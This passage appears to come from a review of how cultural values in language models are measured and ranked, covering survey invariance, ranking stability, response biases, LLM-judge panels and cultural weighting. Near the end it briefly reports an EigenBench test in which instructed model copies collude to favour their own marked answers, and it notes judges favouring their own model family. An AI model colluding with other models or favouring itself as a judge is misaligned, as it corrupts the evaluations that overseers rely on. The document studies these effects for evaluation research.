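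The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. In a 2021 article, Sokolov examined a measure of authoritarian ideas about democracy, such as the belief that military rule is an essential part of it. The measure failed even the test of equal structure, but Sokolov defended it as formative, citing its external correlations.

### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

One bias is especially hard to detect with these tests. When a survey asks people how devoted they are to their families, they tend to compare themselves with the people around them. A woman who visits her parents every week may call herself very devoted in a country where most people visit once a month, but not in one where most visit daily. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues described this reference-group effect in 2002. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North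 Americans, but questionnaires had failed to show it.

In the extreme case, everyone's answer depends only on how far they are from their own country's average:

expected answer = 0.5 + loading × (trait − national average)

With a loading of 0.8, a country whose average devotion is 0.30 has an intercept of 0.26, and a country whose average is 0.70 has an intercept of −0.06. Both countries score 0.50, so the survey shows no difference between them. A weaker effect would shrink the difference without removing it. Because comparing themselves with neighbours shifts people's answers to every item in proportion to its loading, the questionnaire can still pass an invariance test.

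Concrete questions reduce the problem. For example, Cappelen and colleagues asked people to divide $1,000 between a relative and a stranger. Respondents answered with an amount of money, so they didn't have to judge whether they were generous by local standards.

Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Suppose a survey asks people how strict they are, from 1 to 5, about hiring on merit. It also describes Ana, who passes over a slightly better-qualified stranger and hires her nephew. A woman in country P gives herself 3 and Ana 2, while a man in country Q gives himself 4 and Ana 5. The man's self-rating is higher, but he considers himself less strict than Ana, and the woman considers herself stricter than Ana. Comparing each of them with Ana therefore reverses their order.

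Gary King and colleagues found a reversal like this in 2004. People in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but after the researchers adjusted the answers with vignettes, the Mexicans scored higher.

Vignettes make a survey longer, and they work only if respondents understand Ana's situation in the same way and judge her by the standard they use for themselves. Both assumptions are harder to defend for values than for political influence. A respondent who thinks family loyalty is part of fairness may rate Ana as perfectly strict, and researchers will then mistake the moral disagreement for a difference in how people use the scale.

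### Other repairs and their costs

| Repair | What researchers do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping items | Remove the questions that work differently across countries | The remaining score covers a narrower concept |
| Dropping countries | Remove the countries that fit worst | The ranking loses the countries that differ most from the rest |
| Partial invariance | Let some items differ, and rely on the others for the comparison | At least half the items usually have to work the same way everywhere |
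| Approximate invariance | Allow small differences in every loading and intercept | Somebody has to decide how small is small enough |

Dropping items can change what a ranking measures. Without the homosexuality item, choice would measure only attitudes to abortion and divorce, and a country could move up because the subject it is least tolerant of had been removed. Dropping countries is no better for a cross-cultural benchmark. Sokolov had to exclude Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia before the choice items fitted acceptably in the fourth wave, but a worldwide ranking needs to include countries like these.

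Approximate invariance is the most promising fix for large surveys, but how much variation it can allow is unsettled. Early advice allowed loadings and intercepts to vary between countries with a variance of up to 0.05, which puts 95% of countries within about 0.44 of the average. Sokolov's 2021 article reports newer simulations in which the variance may have to be 0.01 or lower to recover the ranking accurately, which narrows the range to about 0.20. His own results for choice held with variances of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the wave, so some waves may not meet the newer standard. The method also works best when the differences between countries are small and cancel out, and a few very unusual countries can bias the averages.

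### Borrowing a human scale for a language model

According to Didenko and colleagues, five of the fourteen instruments they reviewed use human questionnaires directly on language models. Any unresolved problem in comparing people's scores across cultures also affects a benchmark that does this. For instance, Daryani and colleagues place models and countries on the older version of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and Sokolov lists earlier studies in which both of the map's axes failed invariance tests.

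A model's score alone can't show whether it resembles culture A or culture B. Suppose a model scores 0.49 on the item, halfway between A's 0.50 and B's 0.48. If the model's intercept is 0, like B's, its trait is about 0.61, close to B's 0.60. If its intercept is 0.10, like A's, its trait is about 0.49, close to A's 0.50.

A questionnaire that works well for people may not work for models. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used a 36-item moral questionnaire, partly because its developers had found it invariant across human populations. She gave it to four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, in eight languages and compared their answers with people's. The invariance results show only that the items are related in similar ways among people in different countries. A model's answers about loyalty or purity may be related differently.

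Testing this in models is difficult because factor analysis needs many respondents who differ in the trait. Asking one model the same question a thousand times mostly produces random variation. Researchers could treat each model as a respondent, but Didenko and colleagues tested only twenty models. National surveys often interview a thousand people or more.

A simpler check is to compare one model's answers in two languages item by item. This can expose a single badly translated item. But if every item differs by the same amount, the model may be expressing different values in the two languages or just using the scale differently.

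So far, these scores also do poorly on Welzel's alternative test, which judges a measure by what it predicts. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which the values researchers elicited from models correlated at less than 0.3 with the models' behaviour in a donation task. In another, the correlations between a model's values and its ratings of matching actions were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, though several were negative or not statistically significant.

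Even perfect invariance would remove only bias in the measurement, and any bias in the standard would remain. Sokolov makes a related objection to the emancipative index. He argues that it measures how far each society is from an ideal of emancipation, and that when a society is very far from that ideal, we can learn little from this distance about how its own values fit together.

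## Checking that a model's answers are stable

Ranking models assumes that each model's answers are stable enough to rank. Suppose a model favours a better-qualified stranger over an official's nephew in 90% of its answers when it advises on an appointment, but in only 55% when it makes the appointment itself. No single figure describes that model, and its place in a ranking depends on which version of the question the researchers asked.

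To find out how steady the pattern is, researchers can keep the value at stake the same and change one condition at a time:

- the role, such as advising someone or acting for them
- the topic, such as family or work
- the language
- the order of the options
- the answer format, such as a number, a written option or free text
- the sampling, which means asking the same question again, perhaps at another temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words)

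### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings of the same models agree. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Suppose three models have these scores on an axis from obedient to emancipative values:

| | Advising | Acting | Judging others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 (1st) | 0.70 (1st) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Model Y | 0.65 (2nd) | 0.45 (3rd) | 0.80 (2nd) |
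| Model Z | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.75 (3rd) |

The ranks add up to 3 for X, 7 for Y and 8 for Z. If the order had been the same in every role, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9. W compares the spread of the actual totals with the largest spread possible:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. The average is 6, so S = 3² + 1² + 2² = 14, and W = (12 × 14) / (9 × 24) = 0.78. Tied ranks require a small correction.

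Random rankings also agree to some extent. Their average W is 1/m, or 0.33 in this example, and with only three models and three roles, their W is 0.78 or higher about one time in five. A value of W therefore means little without a comparison to what chance would produce for the same numbers of models and rankings.

The example also shows how a model can keep its rank when its score changes. All three models score higher when judging others than when acting. X stays first because its lead is large. Y and Z have similar scores, so they swap places when Y's score falls further than Z's.

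### Twenty models in four roles

GYROval applies this test to the Inglehart–Welzel axes. Its file has 225 items, two of which are identical. Didenko and colleagues gave the items to twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian models, and asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. They also gave eleven of the models a Russian translation, and repeated the English items with those models at the temperature their developers recommend.

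| What changed | Rankings compared | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average W by chance | W that 5% of random rankings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Agreement was better than chance in every case. The values for role and topic could not have reached 1 even if the models were perfectly stable, because each role and each topic has its own small set of items. Didenko and colleagues estimated the highest possible agreement by shuffling items between the sets. On the secular axis, the average correlation between the rankings for different topics was 0.41, close to the estimated maximum of about 0.44, so changing the topic hardly affected the order. For roles the correlation was 0.35, against an estimated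 maximum of 0.56, and changing the role affected the order more than any other change.

The ends of the ranking are more stable than the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes, while GPT-5 and Sonar Pro were always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. When their roles changed, T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th on that axis, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. A published table could reasonably place Claude Sonnet 4.5 above GPT-5 on the emancipative axis, but it should leave most models in the middle unordered.

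The scores themselves varied widely with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over all the models and both axes, the share of answers on the counted side was 0.573 when the model acted for a user and 0.797 when it judged somebody else's behaviour. It was 0.549 for scientific topics and 0.756 for family topics. Both gaps are more than a fifth of the scale, and the gap between roles is over three-quarters of the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models (0.839 and 0.551).

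Some models' scores depend on their role much more than others'. DeepSeek V3.2's emancipative score varied by only 0.071 across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.461. Anyone who plans to let a model make decisions should test it in that role, because its advice may not predict its decisions.

Switching to Russian moved ten of the eleven models towards the emancipative side, but the average shift was only 0.029 on that axis and 0.036 on the secular axis. Eleven of the 22 shifts are statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests if researchers count every answer as separate evidence, but none is if they count each dilemma once. Counting each dilemma once is better for drawing conclusions about dilemmas outside the test. At temperature 0, a typical model gave the same answer to a repeated question about 99.5% of the time, so thirty answers to one dilemma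 contain little more information than a single answer.

Reasoning in writing before answering also made little difference. Five models made the same choice with and without it in 90% to 97% of cases.

### Claims about order and claims about level

A stable ranking of models supports the claim that one model chooses the emancipative side more often than another. To claim that a model chooses that side 80% of the time, researchers also need to state the mix of roles and topics.

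Ranking models by how close their scores are to a population's also requires those scores to stay steady across roles. Suppose the population scores 0.65 in every role. When the models in the example act, X is 0.05 away from the population and Z is 0.15 away, so X is closer. When they judge others, X is 0.25 away and Z is 0.10 away, so Z is closer, even though X scores higher than Z in both roles. A rule that bars models scoring below 0.60 would also give different results by role, since Z would fail it when acting and pass it when judging.

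Researchers can also describe similar values of W, a measure of agreement between rankings, in opposite ways. In an earlier study discussed by Didenko and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five settings. They found an average W of 0.66 and concluded that the rankings were not invariant. Didenko and colleagues found values of 0.74 and 0.51 across roles and concluded that the order was preserved. The first conclusion is relative to perfect agreement and the second to chance. For choosing between two models, the range of ranks each one occupied is more informative than W.

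### A habit can be stable too

GYROval's fixed option order, its most serious weakness, can also make the ranking look steadier than it is. Because the counted side usually comes second, a model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in every role, topic and language, which would raise W.

Such habits can be strong. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time. They plan to run some of the models again with the options reversed. They could have done this in the original study, without adding any runs, by reversing the options in half of the thirty nearly identical repeats.

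The fixed order also weakens their evidence from inside the models. In four models with public parameters, they found an internal signal that predicted which side the model would choose, and altering the signal reversed at least half of the choices they tested. The signal might represent a value, but since the counted side usually came second, it might instead represent a tendency to choose the second option.

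Another limit is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the twenty ranked models, generated the items in English. Three experts accepted 91 of its scenarios, and the researchers used these as prompts to generate the rest. No people have answered the items, so the scores can't show how close a model is to any population. The researchers also used only one prompt template. In another study they cite, W fell below 0.55 across prompt wordings on 10 of 25 tasks, so GYROval's ranking might also change with the wording.

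### Separating traits from response habits

Psychologists have long detected such habits in questionnaires by including items that describe opposite traits, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this method on 56 models. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, they estimated

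trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

where F is the average answer to items like the first and R the average answer to items like the second. A model with F = 4.5 and R = 3.5 has a trait score of 3.5, slightly on the anxious side, and a bias of 1.0 towards agreement. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would have given it 4.5 and made it look very anxious.

The correlation between the same two averages, r, shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because people with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under Meyer and colleagues' statistical model, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variance. For anxiety-related items, r was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in models.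 Across five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

They then extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks, including choices between gambles. The more one-sided a scale's items were, the more consistent the models appeared. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a scale's items agree with one another, reached 0.85 to 0.96 on one-sided scales and fell below zero on balanced ones. A high alpha on one-sided items may therefore reflect only a consistent response habit.

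These scales cover personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not apply to moral values. Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and five gave the same number to every personality item, although leaving those five out did not change the pattern. Capable models showed less bias. On the scales that allow the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for models with public parameters, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person.

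The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, so it can be large even when the bias is small, if the models hardly differ in the trait. A small bias would matter little when describing a single model, but it would still be a problem when ranking models, because a ranking is based on those differences.

Didenko and colleagues decided against using Meyer and colleagues' measure on GYROval because a choice between two legitimate actions has no scale midpoint and no reverse-worded items. But Meyer and colleagues also analysed gambles, comparing problems in which the risky option was A with problems in which it was B, and this suggests a version that would work. Didenko and colleagues could present every GYROval item in both orders. If a model chose the counted side 90% of the time when it came second and 50% when it came first, the average, 70%, would estimate the model's preference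 for that side, and half the gap, 20 points, would estimate its bias toward the second position.

### Changing the answer format

Small changes in format can also shift a model's answers by a large amount compared with the differences between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether models had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. So asking for "Rather important" instead of "2" could shift a model's answer by more than a typical country differs from the international average.

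This finding is most damaging to rankings by closeness, because a shift of that size can easily change which country a model resembles most. Its effect on the order of the models is less clear, because the order would stay the same if all five moved by the same amount in the same direction.

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models reveal without being asked about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in opposite styles, for example one individualist and one collectivist. Five models then judged 600 such pairs, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions. These preferences were also unstable across formats. In another test, a model's similarity to a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted its similarity on others. This is a reason not to draw conclusions about "cultural alignment" in general from the two Inglehart–Welzel axes.

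Mazeika and colleagues found that models value lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues gave a model the option of indifference between two outcomes, the main findings did not replicate. This suggests that forced choices can turn very weak preferences into large exchange rates between lives. But an indifference option also makes it easy for a model to give the socially approved answer. A model might rate all lives as equal and still favour one nationality when it has to allocate a hospital bed, so a test needs questions both with and without the option.

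### Sorting values against one another

Another way to control response habits is to limit how many statements a respondent can rate highly. In a Q-sort, people arrange statements in columns from highest to lowest priority, and each column holds a fixed number. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program then filled the columns.

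The models each did the sort ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 sorts in total. Zheng and colleagues measured stability as the average correlation between repeated sorts. Some models, such as Qwen3-8B, produced almost the same sort every time, but consistent sorts were not necessarily close to the human ones. The wording of the prompt also made a notable difference, so forced sorting removes yes-saying, but a model's priorities still depend on how researchers ask.

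To compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues derived three human viewpoints from differences between people, but they derived each model's structure from differences between its own repeated sorts, which may be largely random. If a model always gave the same sort, there would be no variation to analyse, and they would have to compare its average sort with the human viewpoints instead. That simpler comparison seems better for every model, because it uses the priorities a model usually expresses.

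### From stated values to behaviour

Even a perfectly stable questionnaire score may not predict what a model does. Besides the weak correlations with donations and ratings of actions, Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study that compared models' questionnaire answers with their free-text responses to concrete situations. Across 14 model configurations, the median correlation between the value rankings from the two methods was only 0.04.

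A model's choices in dilemmas may be more stable than its stated priorities. In another cited study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices had an agreement score of 0.76 across five contexts, where 1 is perfect agreement, while its stated priorities scored 0.55. GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 0.69 and 0.63. These results are a reason to use items in which a model has to decide something, such as whom to appoint, rather than items that ask how much it values fairness. But a model's decision in a story may differ from what it does in practice, so researchers who want to know how it screens real job applications have to test it on that task.

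### When a change of language is adaptation

It may be appropriate for a model's answers to change with the language of the question, although this section has so far treated changes as faults. A good adviser might give a Korean family and a Dutch family different advice about an elderly father, because the two families differ in what their members expect of one another. On this view, a model that gave identical answers in every language would impose one culture's priorities on everybody. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) takes no side, since variation between languages can bring a model closer to local values but also makes it less consistent.

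To separate adaptation from noise, researchers need human answers to the same items from speakers of each language. Suppose a model appoints the stranger 90% of the time in English and 70% in Hindi, and 60% of Hindi speakers would appoint the stranger. The change is probably adaptation if it meets three conditions:

1. It is larger than the changes that come from repeating or rewording the question within one language. If rewording moves the answers by 3 points, a shift of 20 points is not just noise.
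2. It brings the model closer to speakers of that language. Here the distance to Hindi speakers falls from 30 points to 10.
3. It is specific to that language. If the model also dropped to 70% in Russian and Arabic, whatever Russian and Arabic speakers thought, it would merely be answering differently outside English.

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that models adapt in this way. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with public parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their datasets came from China and used Chinese annotators' judgments as the correct answers. If models adapted to the language, Chinese prompts should have matched these judgments best. Russian prompts matched them best, with a score of 0.51 out of 1, and English prompts also scored slightly higher than Chinese ones. The differences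 were small, so this is stronger evidence that Chinese prompts had no special advantage than that Russian prompts had one.

In a second dataset, native speakers of each language supplied the judgments. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models matched Hindi speakers badly when answering in Hindi, but these scores don't show whether the same models would have matched them better or worse in English, which is the comparison that the second condition requires. Poor comprehension of Hindi or greater disagreement among the Hindi annotators could explain the low score.

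Farid and colleagues also examined the reasoning of the model with the best average score. In every language except Hindi, the model most often used utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare. In Hindi, it most often reasoned from duties, which the researchers see as broadly consistent with research on South Asian morality. But the model reasoned in much the same way in Arabic, Chinese and Russian as in English, so most of the changes in its verdicts don't seem to come from adopting a local moral outlook.

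*LLMs and Cultural Values* comes closer to the full test. It put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and repeated each prompt 12 times, so shifts between languages can be compared with ordinary variation. Changing the language changed the answers, but telling a model in English to reply as, say, a Turkish person brought it closer to Turkish survey answers than asking in Turkish did. Combining the two worked no better than the English instruction alone. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

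Differences in translation can look like either result. In English, one question asks whether casual sex is justifiable. The official German version refers to frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model with the same views in all three languages could reasonably give three different answers.

Even a shift that meets all three conditions might be unwelcome, for instance if the model more often recommends appointing a relative when asked in languages whose speakers favour family. A user's language is also a rough guide to what they want. A woman who asks in Hindi about a council job in London may need advice that fits the council's rules.

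## Choosing the judges and combining the scores

A model that always recommends the better-qualified stranger over the official's nephew can still move up or down a ranking, depending on who judges any free-text replies and how the scores are combined if the benchmark uses several cultures' standards. Both choices can favour one culture while looking neutral.

### From a constitution to a score

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have language models judge one another. (The lead author is Jonathn Chang, not the philosopher Ruth Chang.) They presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has six steps:

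1. Researchers write a constitution, which is a list of criteria for comparing two answers. One of the eight criteria for kindness prefers the answer that "considers impacts on all potentially affected parties".
2. They collect scenarios, mainly questions from the online forum r/AskReddit.
3. Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution.
4. A third model, which isn't told who wrote the answers, comments on each one in the light of the constitution. It then picks the better answer on each criterion or declares a tie. It compares the answers in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.
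5. From about 30,000 such comparisons, the researchers estimate a trust matrix T. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all the models' answers, so each judge's row adds up to 1.
6. They find the scores t that satisfy t = tT.

Written out for one model, the last equation is

tⱼ = t₁T₁ⱼ + t₂T₂ⱼ + … + tₙTₙⱼ

A model's score is the average trust that the judges place in it, weighted by the judges' own scores. The scores therefore depend on each other. A computer can find them by starting with equal weights, calculating the scores, using them as the new weights, and repeating until they stop changing. Google's original method for ranking web pages similarly gave more weight to links from important pages.

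Weighting the judges this way assumes that a model which follows the constitution better is also better at judging whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may hold for only some traits. A kind model is probably good at recognising kindness, but a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speech.

### Three constitutions, three rankings

Chang and colleagues ranked eight models on three constitutions. They converted the scores to a scale like chess ratings, where a model with an average share of the trust gets 1500.

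| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

Kimi K2 ranks first on deep ecology, the view that all life has value apart from its usefulness to people, and last on conservatism. Grok 4 does the opposite. On kindness, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick means Gemini's judgments counted for about twice as much as Llama's.

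Six of the eight conservatism scores lie within 24 points of one another. Their order means little, because a model's score varied with a standard deviation of up to 16 points across the constitutions that five models each drafted from the same ten principles. The principles came from Russell Kirk, an American conservative thinker, and the criteria include defending the link between freedom and private property and preferring local responsibility to central authority. A Confucian conservative might add filial duty and leave out private property. Comparing drafts can't reveal this bias, because they all start from Kirk's principles.

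### Checking the judges against people

To test the method, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared answers using the kindness criteria. Chang and colleagues then measured how differently any two judges distributed their trust among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average difference was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models match human judgments about as closely as people match each other's.

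The result is slightly better for the models than it looks, because the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two people is about 0.37, so the models were closer to these people than the people were to each other. But seven people can't represent the world's cultures, and they judged only kindness, which is less divisive than conservatism or deep ecology.

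Chang and colleagues also applied the method to a test of graduate-level science without giving the judges the correct answers. It ranked 15 models in an order close to the true one (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). This result may not carry over to values. Competent judges tend to agree about physics because the same answer is right for all of them, but they may agree about kindness because they learned from similar texts.

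### One constitution, many readings

A persona is an instruction to adopt a certain character. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas (utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic, corporate, and one with no instruction). Each persona applied both when the model answered and when it judged. They attribute 79% of the variation in kindness scores to the persona and 21% to the model.

The 79% is what remains after the differences between the models' averages are removed, so it also includes effects of particular combinations of model and persona. It would probably have been smaller with five similar personas. Even so, a company's instructions to a model may affect its score more than the choice of model does, and a ranking of models without instructions may not hold for the products people use.

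Personas also change how a judge reads the criteria. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures, who answered questions and judged one another on the same kindness constitution. Chang and colleagues used the comparisons to estimate which aspects of kindness each judge weighted most. The judges ranged from secular to sacred, with the physicist Richard Feynman and Lenin at the secular end and Pope Francis at the sacred end. Martin Luther King scored highest for kindness overall, and Lenin and Nietzsche scored lowest.

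Claude 3.5 Haiku imitated all 20 people, so the spread shows how that model portrays religious and secular figures, and real believers may judge differently. But the spread also shows that the eight written criteria leave room for interpretation. If judges interpret them differently, the result depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel.

### When most judges share an outlook

As an illustration, suppose two secular models and one religious model judge one another. Each judge gives weight 2 to models that share its outlook, including itself, and weight 1 to the others, then divides by the total so its weights add up to 1. A secular judge gives the two secular models 0.4 each and the religious model 0.2. The religious judge gives the secular models 0.25 each and itself 0.5.

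If r is the religious model's score, the secular models share the remaining 1 − r, and t = tT requires

r = 0.2(1 − r) + 0.5r

so r = 0.286, and each secular model scores 0.357. Now replace one secular model with a second religious one. By the same calculation, each religious model scores 0.357 and the secular model 0.286. The order of the two outlooks has reversed, though the models that remain behave exactly as before.

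Weighting judges by their own scores increases the majority's advantage. If every judge in the first panel counted equally, the scores would be 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The advantage also grows as the majority gets larger. With nine secular models and one religious one, each secular model would score 0.104 and the religious model 0.060.

Researchers can remove the advantage by comparing the models two at a time and giving each outlook the same total weight. Secular judges then prefer a secular model to a religious one at odds of two to one, and religious judges prefer the religious model at the same odds, so the models tie regardless of how many judges hold each outlook. However, this method requires someone to sort the judges by outlook first.

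Chang and colleagues tested how much the make-up of the panel affects the scores. With four models on the panel, Grok 4 led GPT 4.1 on kindness by 1501 to 1482. After they added two Claude models, GPT 4.1 led by 1487 to 1478. The two models changed places in the ranking, although gaps this small may be noise, and Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively stable.

Chang and colleagues also tested collusion. They added up to five copies of a model to a group of three honest personas and instructed the copies to put the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers that contained it. The colluders scored higher as their number grew, while the honest personas' scores hardly changed. The colluders didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

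Levine (2026), who co-wrote EigenBench, says in the slides *Measuring AI Values* that EigenBench resists collusion because it reduces the weight of models that disagree with the consensus. This helps against a few dishonest judges, but it also reduces the weight of an honest judge from a minority culture.

### How judge models behave in practice

Real judge models favour answers from their own model family, though by much less than in the illustration. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers to 194 general prompts in English.

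To avoid mistaking quality for favouritism, they compared the scores that different judges gave the same family's answers. Answers from the Yi family won 49.7% of the available points when a Yi model judged them and 42.1% on average when models from other families did. All four families scored higher when a model from their own family was the judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, compared with 33 points in the illustration.

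If the comparison had tested only whether each judge supported its own family more than other families, Qwen would have looked very biased and Yi not biased at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Familiarity may explain part of this favouritism. Text from a judge's own family was much easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. If it is, answers in a style that is rare in a judge's training data could lose marks whatever values they express.

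Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, whoever made those models. It reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to the judge, and a relationship remains after controlling for accuracy.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

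n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges were worth only two, and recommends looking for models that reason differently instead of enlarging the panel. Both calculations need correct answers to identify the judges' errors. In a value benchmark, a bias shared by all the judges won't show up as an error unless people from several cultures have judged the same answers.

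People from different cultures may judge the same text differently. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five for each of 12 countries, to decide whether an AI system in a short text showed a fault such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The texts raised 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether helping someone with a practical task endorses the false belief behind it. The majority verdicts of all 12 countries matched on only one question, and on at least four questions some countries gave opposite verdicts.

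Part of this disagreement is probably due to chance. If 60% of people everywhere preferred one of two verdicts on a text, the majority in a group of five would still prefer the other verdict in about four countries out of twelve. The texts also had local settings, so people in different countries weren't judging exactly the same texts. The judge model that Ayad and colleagues chose for their main experiment matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. Judge models generally did best where the local people agreed with one another.

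Disagreement among people doesn't always explain a judge model's failures, though. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared judge models' scores for AI-generated stories with ratings from five African communities. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another moderately well. Yet the correlations the paper lists between their ratings and the models' scores run from only 0.26 to 0.33, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A benchmark's developers should therefore check the judge separately in each community the benchmark covers. *Jury Duty* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how well a judge agrees with each of several groups, because neither giving the judge a persona nor showing it examples removed the differences.

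### Weighting the cultures

The scores from each culture's judges or answer key are usually combined into one. Suppose three models have these illustrative marks out of 100 under the standards of cultures F, G and H.

| | F's standard | G's standard | H's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model Y | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| Model Z | 60 | 55 | 60 |

Z has the lowest mark in every column, so it comes last under any set of positive weights. The order of X and Y depends on the rule:

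| Rule | X | Y | Z | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights per country | 70 | 70 | 58.3 | X and Y tie |
| Weights by population, if F has 50 million people, G 30 million and H 20 million | 72 | 70.5 | 58.5 | X |
| Weights by population, if F has 30 million people, G 50 million and H 20 million | 68 | 71.5 | 57.5 | Y |
| Worst mark under any standard | 60 | 65 | 55 | Y |

**Equal weights per country** stop large countries from outweighing small ones, but they give someone in Iceland thousands of times as much influence as someone in India and make the result depend on borders. If H split into two countries that kept the same standard, that standard would count twice, and X would win by 70 to 68.75. A benchmark that covers twenty European countries and three African ones has a similar problem, even if it weights all 23 equally.

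**Weighting countries by population** counts people equally, which fits better with equal regard for everyone, but it lets a few very large countries decide the result. National averages also hide minorities, and people within one country disagree so much about impartiality that it may make more sense to weight groups within countries.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in conversation, and adjusted the results to match each country's census. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A panel of young volunteers would therefore have produced a different ranking.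 People often had no preference on the questions closest to values: 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, but only 10% were ties when people chose an overall winner.

Census weights can correct for too many young people in a sample, but not for differences between volunteers and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), which ranks models by users' votes, warns that its ranking depends on who chooses to take part and should be read as indicative.

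**Worst-case scoring** ranks each model by its lowest score, so a high score from one culture can't offset a low score from another. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related rule changes which models rank highest.

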